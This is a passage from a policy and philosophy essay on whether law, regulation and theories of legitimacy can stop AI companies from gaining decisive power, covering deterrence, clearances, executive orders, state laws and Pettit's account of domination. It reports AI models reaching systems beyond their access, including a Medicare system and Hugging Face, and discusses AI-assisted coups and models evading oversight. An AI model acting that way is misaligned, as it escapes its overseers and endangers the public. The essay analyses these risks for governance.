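Punishment also depends on who is in office. In November 2022 a jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, leader of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but President Trump commuted the sentence on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An executive who acted with a President's support, as in some of Forethought's coup scenarios, might expect similar clemency.

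### When a threat deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, the threat of punishment deters a person who cares only about costs and benefits if

*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the size of the penalty and *g* is the gain from the crime. All three are measured on the same scale.

Suppose a crime would gain the offender 100 and the penalty is 500. If the chance of punishment is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 150, which is more than the gain, so the threat deters. Now suppose a successful crime would let the offender disable the police, corrupt the evidence or intimidate the court, cutting the chance of punishment to 3 per cent. The expected penalty falls to 15, and the threat no longer deters.

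For most crimes, a state that catches few offenders can partly make up for it with harsher sentences. Here, with a 3 per cent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be more than 3,333. But the law cannot do much more to a person than take everything he owns and imprison him for life, and the gain here may be control of a country. The crime therefore lowers the chance of punishment (*p*) and raises the gain (*g*), while the penalty (*F*) is already at its maximum.

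This version favours the pessimist by treating the gain as certain, when someone who tries to seize power gets it only if the attempt succeeds. Let *s* be the chance of success, and suppose the state punishes 90 per cent of those who fail and nobody who succeeds. The expected penalty is 500 × 0.9 × (1 − *s*), and the expected gain is 100 × *s*. The threat then deters anyone who puts the chance of success below about 82 per cent. If the gain is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold drops to about 31 per cent.

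With these invented numbers, criminal law would still deter an executive who was unsure of winning, and today's executives would have good reason to be unsure. It would not deter one who was confident of winning, or who valued the prize highly enough to take the risk. Better AI could make an executive confident by improving the plan and estimating its chances. The model also assumes that offenders weigh the prize against the punishment, but a person who believed he was saving the world might not care about prison.

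### Shavell's conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when a society should make people pay for the harm they cause and when it should set safety rules in advance.

The first is knowledge. If companies understand the risks of their work better than officials do, the state should let them choose their own precautions and hold them liable for the results. Most AI research happens inside the laboratories, which seems to favour liability. But a company cannot weigh a risk it has not seen. Anthropic has warned investors that it may notice an acceleration in its own research only afterwards, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm.

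Shavell's second consideration is whether the company could pay for the harm. A firm with assets of $1 billion has no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss above $1 billion. Even a company worth more than a trillion dollars could not compensate a country for losing its government.

Third, liability works badly if the people responsible may never face a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace or appears years later. Shavell was thinking of problems such as pollution. A defendant with decisive power could also avoid a lawsuit by preventing the court from sitting, a cause Shavell did not discuss.

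The fourth consideration, administrative cost, favours liability, because courts are needed only when someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. Inspecting a handful of frontier AI companies would cost little compared with what they spend on data centres, though delays to useful products would add to the cost.

These considerations are mixed for the ordinary harms of AI, such as bad advice or a leaked database, and lawsuits may deal with much of the harm. For decisive power, the second and third strongly favour prior control, and the first does less than usual to offset them. Shavell expected the best arrangement to combine liability with regulation, so his analysis gives a reason not to rely on antitrust and criminal law alone, but no reason to abandon them.

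### Accomplices and early steps

A defender of the companies can reply that all this describes the last moment of a seizure of power, and that the law can intervene much earlier. Before a company holds decisive power, the police and courts still work normally. Anyone who joins a plot during those months faces the usual risk of punishment, whatever would happen if the plot succeeded.

The reply is strongest for accomplices. An engineer who helps build a back door into a military system would not rule the country herself. Suppose her reward is worth 5 on the scale used above, her penalty would be 100, and she has a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Her expected penalty is 30, six times her gain. She can also improve her position by confessing first, because prosecutors offer lenient terms to the first conspirator who testifies. Anyone the executive recruits may make the same calculation,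 so each additional accomplice raises the chance that he is punished while the state can still act.

This is a good argument only if the plot needs many people and they realise what they are taking part in. An engineer who works on one component may not realise it. If AI replaced the accomplices, it would have no reason to fear prison or bargain with a prosecutor. Conspiracy law might not apply either, because it requires an agreement between at least two people, and an executive who planned a coup with only his company's AI would be acting alone. Prosecutors could still charge him with attempting some other crime, such as hacking, but they would have to prove his intent without a human witness to his plans.

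## What officials can learn and require in advance

If an executive plotted only with his company's AI, prosecutors would have no accomplice to question. Officials would have to discover the danger some other way, and early enough to stop it. Of the laws cited in the reply from existing law, the rules on security clearances apply earliest, because officials vet people and companies before they have done anything wrong.

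### What a clearance controls

A *personnel clearance* is an official finding that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts. People who pass may still see only the classified information their job requires.

A *facility clearance* is a similar finding about a company. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that involves secret material. Its most senior managers then need clearances, and the company has to appoint a security officer, watch for insiders who might steal secrets and admit government inspectors.

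Officials also examine who owns the company. If a foreign owner could influence its management, the company must reduce that influence before it can get or keep a clearance. For a small stake, the board may only have to pass a resolution barring the foreign owner from classified work. A foreign parent with full control may have to transfer its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in AI companies as widely as possible, including to foreign governments, would trigger these rules if any one foreign buyer gained real influence.

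The executive has wide discretion over clearances. In 1983 the Navy refused one to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident submarine base, because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, and he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that refusal. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive should judge who might betray a secret unless Congress says otherwise. Judges still have some power, since later that year the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. But an AI company that lost its clearance would probably have an even harder time in court than Anthropic had with the supply-chain designations.

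This power depends on the company wanting access to secrets. Under the President's order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which usually leaves out research that a company does with its own money. (Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act makes such data secret whoever produces it.) A company can therefore train a very powerful model with staff who have no clearances. If the government withdraws the company's facility clearance, the company loses its secret contracts but keeps the model. To meet the objection from decisive power, officials must learn things from the company, but clearances mostly govern what the company may learn from the government.

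### When Australia learned of the Medicare access

Officials may learn of an AI incident weeks after it happens, as a case in Australia shows. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

Those 12 weeks contain two delays with different remedies. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its own model had done, so a duty to report would not have helped. Somebody would have had to watch the model more closely while it ran to shorten that delay. OpenAI then knew for at least ten days before the government did, and a strict reporting deadline could have shortened that second delay.

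If research moved ten times as fast as usual, as in the earlier illustration, a company could make about 28 months of ordinary progress in 12 weeks. This case was also relatively easy to detect, because the model had reached into somebody else's computers. Outsiders have no such chance to notice a model that stays on its developer's machines. The US government can demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but officials need to know enough to ask for it.

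### The voluntary testing route

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal attempt to give officials an earlier look. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process that works like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
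2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners.

The developer can decline at every step. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" for the laboratories and said the order was meant only for models with a real jump in hacking ability.

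The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order could also miss models that give a company decisive power. Its test measures only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing weapons or speeding up AI research might not qualify. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so there is no date to count from if a company plans to keep its model to itself.

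Officials then had to write a framework to fill in the details, and they have kept it secret. An official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but by 13 October the administration still had not published it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

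In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming any licence, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

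Later that month, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies got early access to the newest models, a choice the laboratories used to make. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report.

Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on how the word is used. Under an ordinary licensing law, an activity is illegal without permission, the conditions are public and a company can appeal a refusal. No statute made it illegal to release GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and waited anyway. Conner's examples are good evidence that officials could control what AI companies released in the summer of 2026. They also support the objection from official discretion, since neither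 Congress nor the public had seen the rules. He imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, and notes that it could do so secretly.

Conner's argument does not depend on his criticism of this President. He accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, after the deadline for the framework had passed with nothing made public, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

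### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the Vice President presented the accord as reflecting the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

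The accord had no public timetable until officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as they did in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases.

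These controls could cover a model that a company never releases, because their aim doesn't depend on a sale. In this respect the accord suits the problem better than the testing route does. But the company picks the auditor, pays the internal team and appoints the committee. If an auditor found something alarming, only the company could stop the work.

The accord may still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A person suing an AI company for negligence could then argue that a careful company would have hired an auditor. The FTC might also treat a company's broken public promise as deceptive. Either action would come only after the harm or the broken promise. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day, but it mostly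 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and imposes no obligations on private companies.

### State laws

States have done more to bind the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

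The California law also covers models that a company keeps for itself. A large developer has to assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and normally sends a summary of the assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Employees who report serious dangers have some protection against retaliation. A defender of the companies can fairly say that elected legislators have passed a law covering the situation the legitimacy objection is about.

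In that situation, though, the Act only requires information, and the company writes the summary. No official can use the Act to stop a training run. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic was taking in about every 11 minutes in May. The Act also defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly as events that cause death or injury, though it also covers some cases of models deceiving their developers. The Medicare access might well not have qualified as a critical incident.

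New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. *United States*, Tam's survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, adds that Connecticut has taken a narrower approach, with rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. An audit helps with the weakness of self-reporting because someone else checks the company's account. But a compliance audit can only test a company against its existing duties, and an auditor who finds a breach reports it and cannot shut anything down.

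These laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February the White House called a frontier AI bill in Utah "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

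Congress can override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would cover developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. As first written, it would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive, but the full revised text was still not public on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). In a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, criticised a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state rules for three years, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). As of that week, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

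### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of a year's revenue at its May rate would be about $1.4 billion, compared with California's $1 million.

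The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carry systemic risk, and it places stricter duties on their developers. These companies must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may hear of it before its launch.

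But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. It exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses a private model to build products for Europeans might struggle to rely on that exclusion, but the Act would not apply to one that sold nothing in Europe. The Commission also cannot shut down a data centre in Texas, although the threat of losing several hundred million customers would make most companies take its demands seriously.

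The table compares these rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Does it bind the company? | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? | Who can halt work under it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security clearances | Only if the company wants classified work | Only where the work involves secrets | Officials, but only the classified work |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | No | A developer may ask for a test, but the process assumes a release | Nobody; officials have used export controls to restrict releases |
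| White House accord | No | Its controls could | The company |
| California's law, from January 2026 | Yes | Yes, through risk assessments and summaries | Nobody |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Yes | Largely, as in California | Nobody |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Yes | Only as far as the company's other duties do | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, for companies in the European market | Mostly no | The Commission can withdraw a model from sale in Europe |

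None of these rules clearly allows an official to stop an American company from training or using a model that it keeps to itself. The state laws are the most useful to officials who want to learn about such a model. Powers to restrict one mostly apply only when a customer or a foreign market is involved.

### Proposals for finding out earlier

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments should begin by requiring companies to tell them which advanced AI models exist. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she points out that Americans must register cars, pesticides and securities offerings, but that no comparable system records the most advanced AI models. She argues that most of what officials know about these models is what the companies have chosen to disclose.

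Under her proposal, a developer would confidentially tell a national registry how large a model is, what data it used, which safety tests it ran and what it knows about the risks. The developer would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

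The scheme's enforcement is clever because it makes customers do much of the checking, but it helps less with a model that has no customers. Hadfield asks whether purely internal use should require registration too. It would have to in order to answer the legitimacy objection, and officials would then need inspectors to do the checking that buyers do in the rest of the scheme.

Regulating the developer avoids part of this difficulty. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. A company that spends billions of dollars on training could then have legal duties covering everything it does, whether or not it releases the resulting model. California's revenue threshold already works partly this way.

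Officials still learn only what the company writes down in a registry or a quarterly summary. *Embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a laboratory for long periods, could see more. Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators in his September essay. In June, Trahan suggested that the federal government accredit private organisations to work inside frontier laboratories and call in federal and state enforcers when a company falls short (quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*).

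METR's study of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access, since the company decided how much of the evidence readers could see. Evaluators invited by a company depend on its goodwill. A statute could change that by making it an offence to obstruct or dismiss them, and by letting them report directly to officials, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do. Evaluators with these protections might have shortened both delays in the Medicare case. As AI does more of a laboratory's work, however, a small group of evaluators will find that work harder to follow, and they may need AI of their own to read the records. If they have to borrow the company's AI, Cotra's worry about relying on Claude for protection from Claude would apply to them too.

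### Proposals for limiting the lead

Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. The government could then buy the leader's best system, and rivals could use it to catch up or to check the leader's other systems. This equal-access rule would also bring private models within reach of existing law, because officials could regulate their release and the customers who buy them.

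However, the rule would spread the dangerous capabilities that officials want to contain, such as Mythos's hacking skills. Congress could allow access only to the government, rival laboratories and vetted companies, which would keep much of the rule's benefit. It would also have to decide what counts as the same model. A company might sell a version with heavy safeguards while its own staff used one without them, and outsiders would need to know a good deal about the company's internal use to notice.

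Cotra's other proposal is to require AI systems to obey the law. If an AI working as an engineer refused to help with a coup, it would restore some of the protection society loses when AI replaces people who might have refused. This is more promising than punishing an executive afterwards because it could prevent the crime. One limit, illustrated by Forethought's scenario of the AI that follows every legal instruction, is that an executive may find a harmful plan that no law forbids.

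An AI system trained to obey the law would also have trouble when the law is in dispute. When Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, such a system at Amazon would have had to decide immediately whether the order was lawful, a question that took Judge Lin six months to settle. Someone would also have to confirm that the training had worked, and if a company could hide a secret loyalty from its customers, it could presumably hide an exception to a rule about obeying the law.

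The newest proposals would protect the laboratories from others. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Officials have made a start. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the Defense Secretary, the NSA and others to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

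There is a good case for this because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without any of the controls on its developer. But a company with excellent security still decides what to do with its own model. Tighter security may even add to the danger Forethought describes if managers use it as a reason to restrict a powerful system to a handful of people. Feldman and colleagues' premise supports the legitimacy objection in one respect, since it implies that a decision about powerful AI is too important to leave to its owners. If a President imposed such measures without Congress, a critic could again object that officials were making up the rules.

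### Whether to license now

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the inventory of existing powers, opposes a licensing system for the time being. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to repeal rules that prove mistaken. Their example is a 1992 law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They would rather governments spent heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that officials can act competently if a serious danger appears.

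This is a reasonable answer to uncertainty about ordinary AI products, but for decisive power it works only if officials can use their flexible powers before the company can resist them. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that recruiting experts and designing lawful authorities takes years, and that a government which waits for unmistakable evidence will probably start too late. Their argument is therefore compatible with a law that lets officials halt a training run in an emergency, even if no company needs permission in normal times. Such a power would provide prior control without the burden of a full licensing system. Officials would also need enough information about what happens inside laboratories to know when an emergency has begun.

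### What the Constitution would allow

If Congress wanted a licensing law, it would have to write one that courts would uphold. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher examine rules that would require government approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They conclude that Congress could, with some care, pass such rules. Scher has an interest in that conclusion because he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence.

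The First Amendment matters because software can be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A federal court in California agreed that his source code was speech. The appeals court distinguished source code from *object code*, which instructs a machine and which few people can read. No ruling in that case binds other courts today. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are closer to object code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build speech protections into any licensing regime regardless.

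Courts are suspicious of a *prior restraint*, an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Even so, Mark and Scher expect judges to allow a licensing requirement for releasing a model, as an administrative restraint with proper safeguards. In 1965 the Supreme Court set such safeguards for film censors, who had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the law did not protect it. A secret framework with no judicial review would do badly by that standard.

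Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend. Congress did something similar for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, but Mark and Scher think courts would presume that a ban on publishing AI research was unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public.

By this reasoning, the First Amendment may be less of an obstacle to regulating a company's internal use of AI, where the legitimacy objection makes law most necessary. A company that uses a private model to design weapons or build a better model is not publishing anything. A rule about that use would look more like regulation of an industrial process than censorship, though a rule that stopped researchers from discussing their methods would raise the First Amendment problem again.

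Mark and Scher consider administrative law the larger obstacle to licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency would need a new statute to create a licensing system. It would then normally have to propose its rules, invite comments and answer them, which can take longer than the life of a model. Congress could write the main thresholds into the statute, or let officials issue temporary orders and defend them in court soon afterwards. The law should also specify when a company becomes entitled to train or sell a model, because the government must generally give a fair hearing before taking away an entitlement.

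*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterms. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a licensing law would need either President Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

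## Whether being subject to law is enough for legitimacy

If Congress passed a licensing law for frontier AI, the courts upheld it and every company obeyed, gaps in the statutes and slow enforcement would no longer matter. A critic could still object that no private company has a right to decisive power. Whether that objection holds depends on what makes power legitimate.

A company might obey the law because officials can compel it to, or it might obey even though it is strong enough to defeat the state. The two cases look alike from outside because the company follows officials' orders in both. Much of the disagreement about legitimacy is about whether obedience is enough if the company could stop obeying at any time.

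In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2019) sorts accounts of state legitimacy by whether they are based on benefit, merit or will. On benefit accounts, a state is legitimate if it does enough good for its citizens. On merit accounts, its legitimacy depends on the skill and fairness of the people in charge. Pettit prefers will accounts, on which a state is legitimate only if it does not hold its citizens in its power. The legitimacy objection needs a will account, because it applies to private control however well the company would use the power. Someone who cared only about results or character would judge each company on its record, and would find the reply from existing law irrelevant.

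### The case that lawful power is legitimate

In a constitutional state, people do not need permission for everything they do or own. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that where the sovereign has made no rule, subjects may act as they think best, and that these liberties "depend on the silence of the law". On this view, a company that trains a model that no statute forbids is using the same freedom as a baker who tries a new recipe.

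The public authorises the company's power by keeping the ability to change the law. Hobbes held that the author of an old law is whoever has the authority to let it continue, even if somebody else first made it. Congress could rewrite the law on AI companies next month, and if it leaves the law alone, its members share responsibility for what the law allows.

There are good reasons for this view. The public does not elect newspaper owners or church leaders, and most people would not want officials to approve them. Requiring a public vote on all private influence would give those officials far more power than it took from anyone else. Pettit's account of citizens' duties also gives the view some support. He argues that people who dislike a legitimate state's laws ought to contest them within the system, through elections, courts, the press, demonstrations or civil disobedience. A critic of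 the AI companies can do all of these things, and can try again after losing.

But the argument assumes that the public can still change the law and enforce the change. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that the people only lend power to their legislature, so lawmakers have no right to give it away. A company that could ignore any statute it disliked would in effect have a veto over Congress. By Locke's reasoning, Congress could not legitimately grant that veto even if every member voted for it.

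Hobbes thought people were free to do much more where the law is silent, but he also worried about private rivals to the state. He listed an excess of corporations among the diseases of a commonwealth and compared them to worms in a man's entrails. Neither writer's argument for lawful liberty covers a power that could put an end to law.

### Permission by silence

No American statute authorizes a company to hold decisive AI. If companies have permission, it comes from the lack of a rule against it. Hobbes thought silence was "sometimes an argument of consent", but it is hard to say when silence should count as consent.

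Silence is evidence of consent when the silent person knew what was happening and could have objected. If a tenant paints her kitchen black and her landlord visits every month for a year without mentioning it, she can fairly assume that he doesn't mind. If he was abroad the whole time, his silence is not evidence either way.

Decisive AI is new to legislators. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith suspects that governments have not regulated AI agents as weapons mainly because the agents are too new and nobody has yet used one for an atrocity. One of his readers compares them to radio-controlled aircraft, which began as a harmless hobby and led to drones that destroy oil refineries. Lawmakers did not approve of private air forces by leaving that hobby alone, and they have not approved of private control of decisive AI by not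 yet regulating AI agents as weapons.

By the end of 2026, ignorance is a weaker excuse. Members of Congress have drafted frontier AI bills, and voters have told pollsters that AI affected their vote. But the FRONTIER Act mostly covers reports, audits and which state laws stay in force. A legislator can debate all of that without asking whether a company may keep a system that could overpower the government.

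Inaction also doesn't prove that Congress could have acted. A majority might want a rule but fail to get it past a presidential veto. In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper presented at New York University in September, Pettit (2026) allows that people can uphold a constitutional rule simply by letting it stand, but only if they had an available way to lift it. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie had argued that a people who sustain a tyrant by obeying him could bring him down by stopping, which Pettit calls a fallacy. Each person obeys expecting others to, and without a shared plan they have no way to stop together. Voters who dislike what AI companies are doing but have no bill or candidate to unite behind are in the same position.

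A legislature's silence on ordinary matters is also easy to correct. A city that lets a new kind of taxi firm operate can regulate it two years later, and little is lost. A legislature that waited too long to regulate decisive AI might lose the chance to do so. Congress's silence can therefore reasonably authorise a company to do research and even to build very capable models, as long as Congress could still reverse course, but it is poor authority for a step that would leave Congress unable to do so.

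### Pettit on domination

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. A Roman slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all day, but only with his master's permission. Pettit calls this condition domination. Another agent dominates you in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. It can interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving you about it or making a credible threat.

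Pettit's modern example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In his terms, she has latitude but not liberty, because she can speak only as long as the boss allows it.

Pettit accepts some inequalities of power. He asks whether people are secure enough in their basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and the use of property, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He thinks law is both necessary and sufficient to protect citizens from one another in this way, and that consumers need this protection in their dealings with corporations. He would therefore agree with much of the reply from existing law, provided that the laws were good enough and the state could still compel the firm.

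A company that could overpower the state is different, because it could remove the law's protection. People's speech and property would be safe from it only as long as it chose to leave them alone. Even if it obeyed every statute for fifty years, citizens would still be in the position of the employee with the tolerant boss. On Pettit's account, perfect obedience would not answer the legitimacy objection if the company could choose not to obey.

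He also distinguishes an agent that has power over you today from one that might acquire it someday. Only the first dominates you, while the second is a danger that people should worry about in proportion to how likely it is. So if no AI company has decisive power yet, Pettit's theory does not show that any of them dominates the public in this way, but it does support controlling them in advance as a precaution.

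A harder case lies in between. Suppose a company cannot yet resist the state, but knows that it could after three more months of work, and nobody can stop it in that time. Strictly speaking, it does not have the power yet. But its executives already decide whether it will, and citizens already depend on their decision. This seems close enough to domination that the distinction between having the power and being able to acquire it does little to defend the company's position.

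Pettit also holds that an agent must know about its power in order to dominate anyone. A company that had not realised what its newest model could do would not meet this condition, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that a company could be in that position. The public would still be exposed to the risk that an executive discovers the power, so domination is not the whole problem.

Since the state protects people from private power, something must protect them from the state. Pettit, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), argues that the state's coercion does not dominate people if they share equally in controlling those who govern. In the 2026 paper he breaks this down by what a state could do to its citizens at will:

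- It could keep them from leaving, so they need a protected right to go.
- It could single some of them out, so they need general laws and independent courts.
- It could impose whatever general laws it liked, so they need elections and ways to challenge decisions.

Under Pettit's test, a system of government is legitimate if people who lose out have good reason to regard the result as tough luck. If the government puts a prison near your house, you may be angry, but under a fair system you need not conclude that someone in power wanted to harm you, because the same procedure would have produced the same result without any ill will.

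A company with decisive power would fail this test badly. If its directors decided where to put the prison, people nearby would have had no say in choosing the directors or the procedure. To pass, the company would have to give everyone subject to its power an equal say in who ran it and a way to challenge its actions, which would effectively make it a government.

### A rival account of the complaint

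The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and caste. He thinks the wrong lies in standing beneath another person as an inferior. Pettit argues that this view gives too much weight to the attitudes of the powerful. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If the problem were inferiority, Pettit says, Torvald could solve it by meaning well and regretting his legal power, even if the law stayed the same.

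By the same reasoning, a chief executive who never used or welcomed decisive power might wrong nobody by holding it. This is the best case for trusting a conscientious company, though it rests on Pettit's reading of his opponent Kolodny, who does want checks on people who hold great power. But executives leave and models can be copied, so the capability could pass to someone who does not share the first executive's attitude.

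Kolodny's main criticism is that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they joined forces, so on Pettit's view you would seem to live under countless masters. If that were right, one AI company would hardly add to the total. Pettit answers that people who have not joined forces are not yet an agent and have no power as one. Whether or not this answer works for neighbours, a company is already organised, with directors who make plans and staff or machines to carry them out.

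### Anderson on private government

On Pettit's view, a company could be legitimate if good laws bind it. Elizabeth Anderson's lectures *When the Market Was "Left"* and *Private Government* show how much unaccountable authority can exist inside a firm that breaks no law.

Elizabeth Anderson describes the typical American workplace as a government that owns all the productive property, plans production centrally, watches what people write and can punish them for their politics or choice of partner. Its subjects cannot vote it out. In Marginal Revolution's *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (2015), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that her description of firms as communist dictatorships may be deliberately hyperbolic. Anderson grants that an employer cannot jail anyone and that the usual punishment is dismissal. But her examples are real. In the early twentieth century, the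 Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to employees' homes, and only workers who kept a clean house, abstained from drinking and ate an approved diet could earn its five-dollar daily wage.

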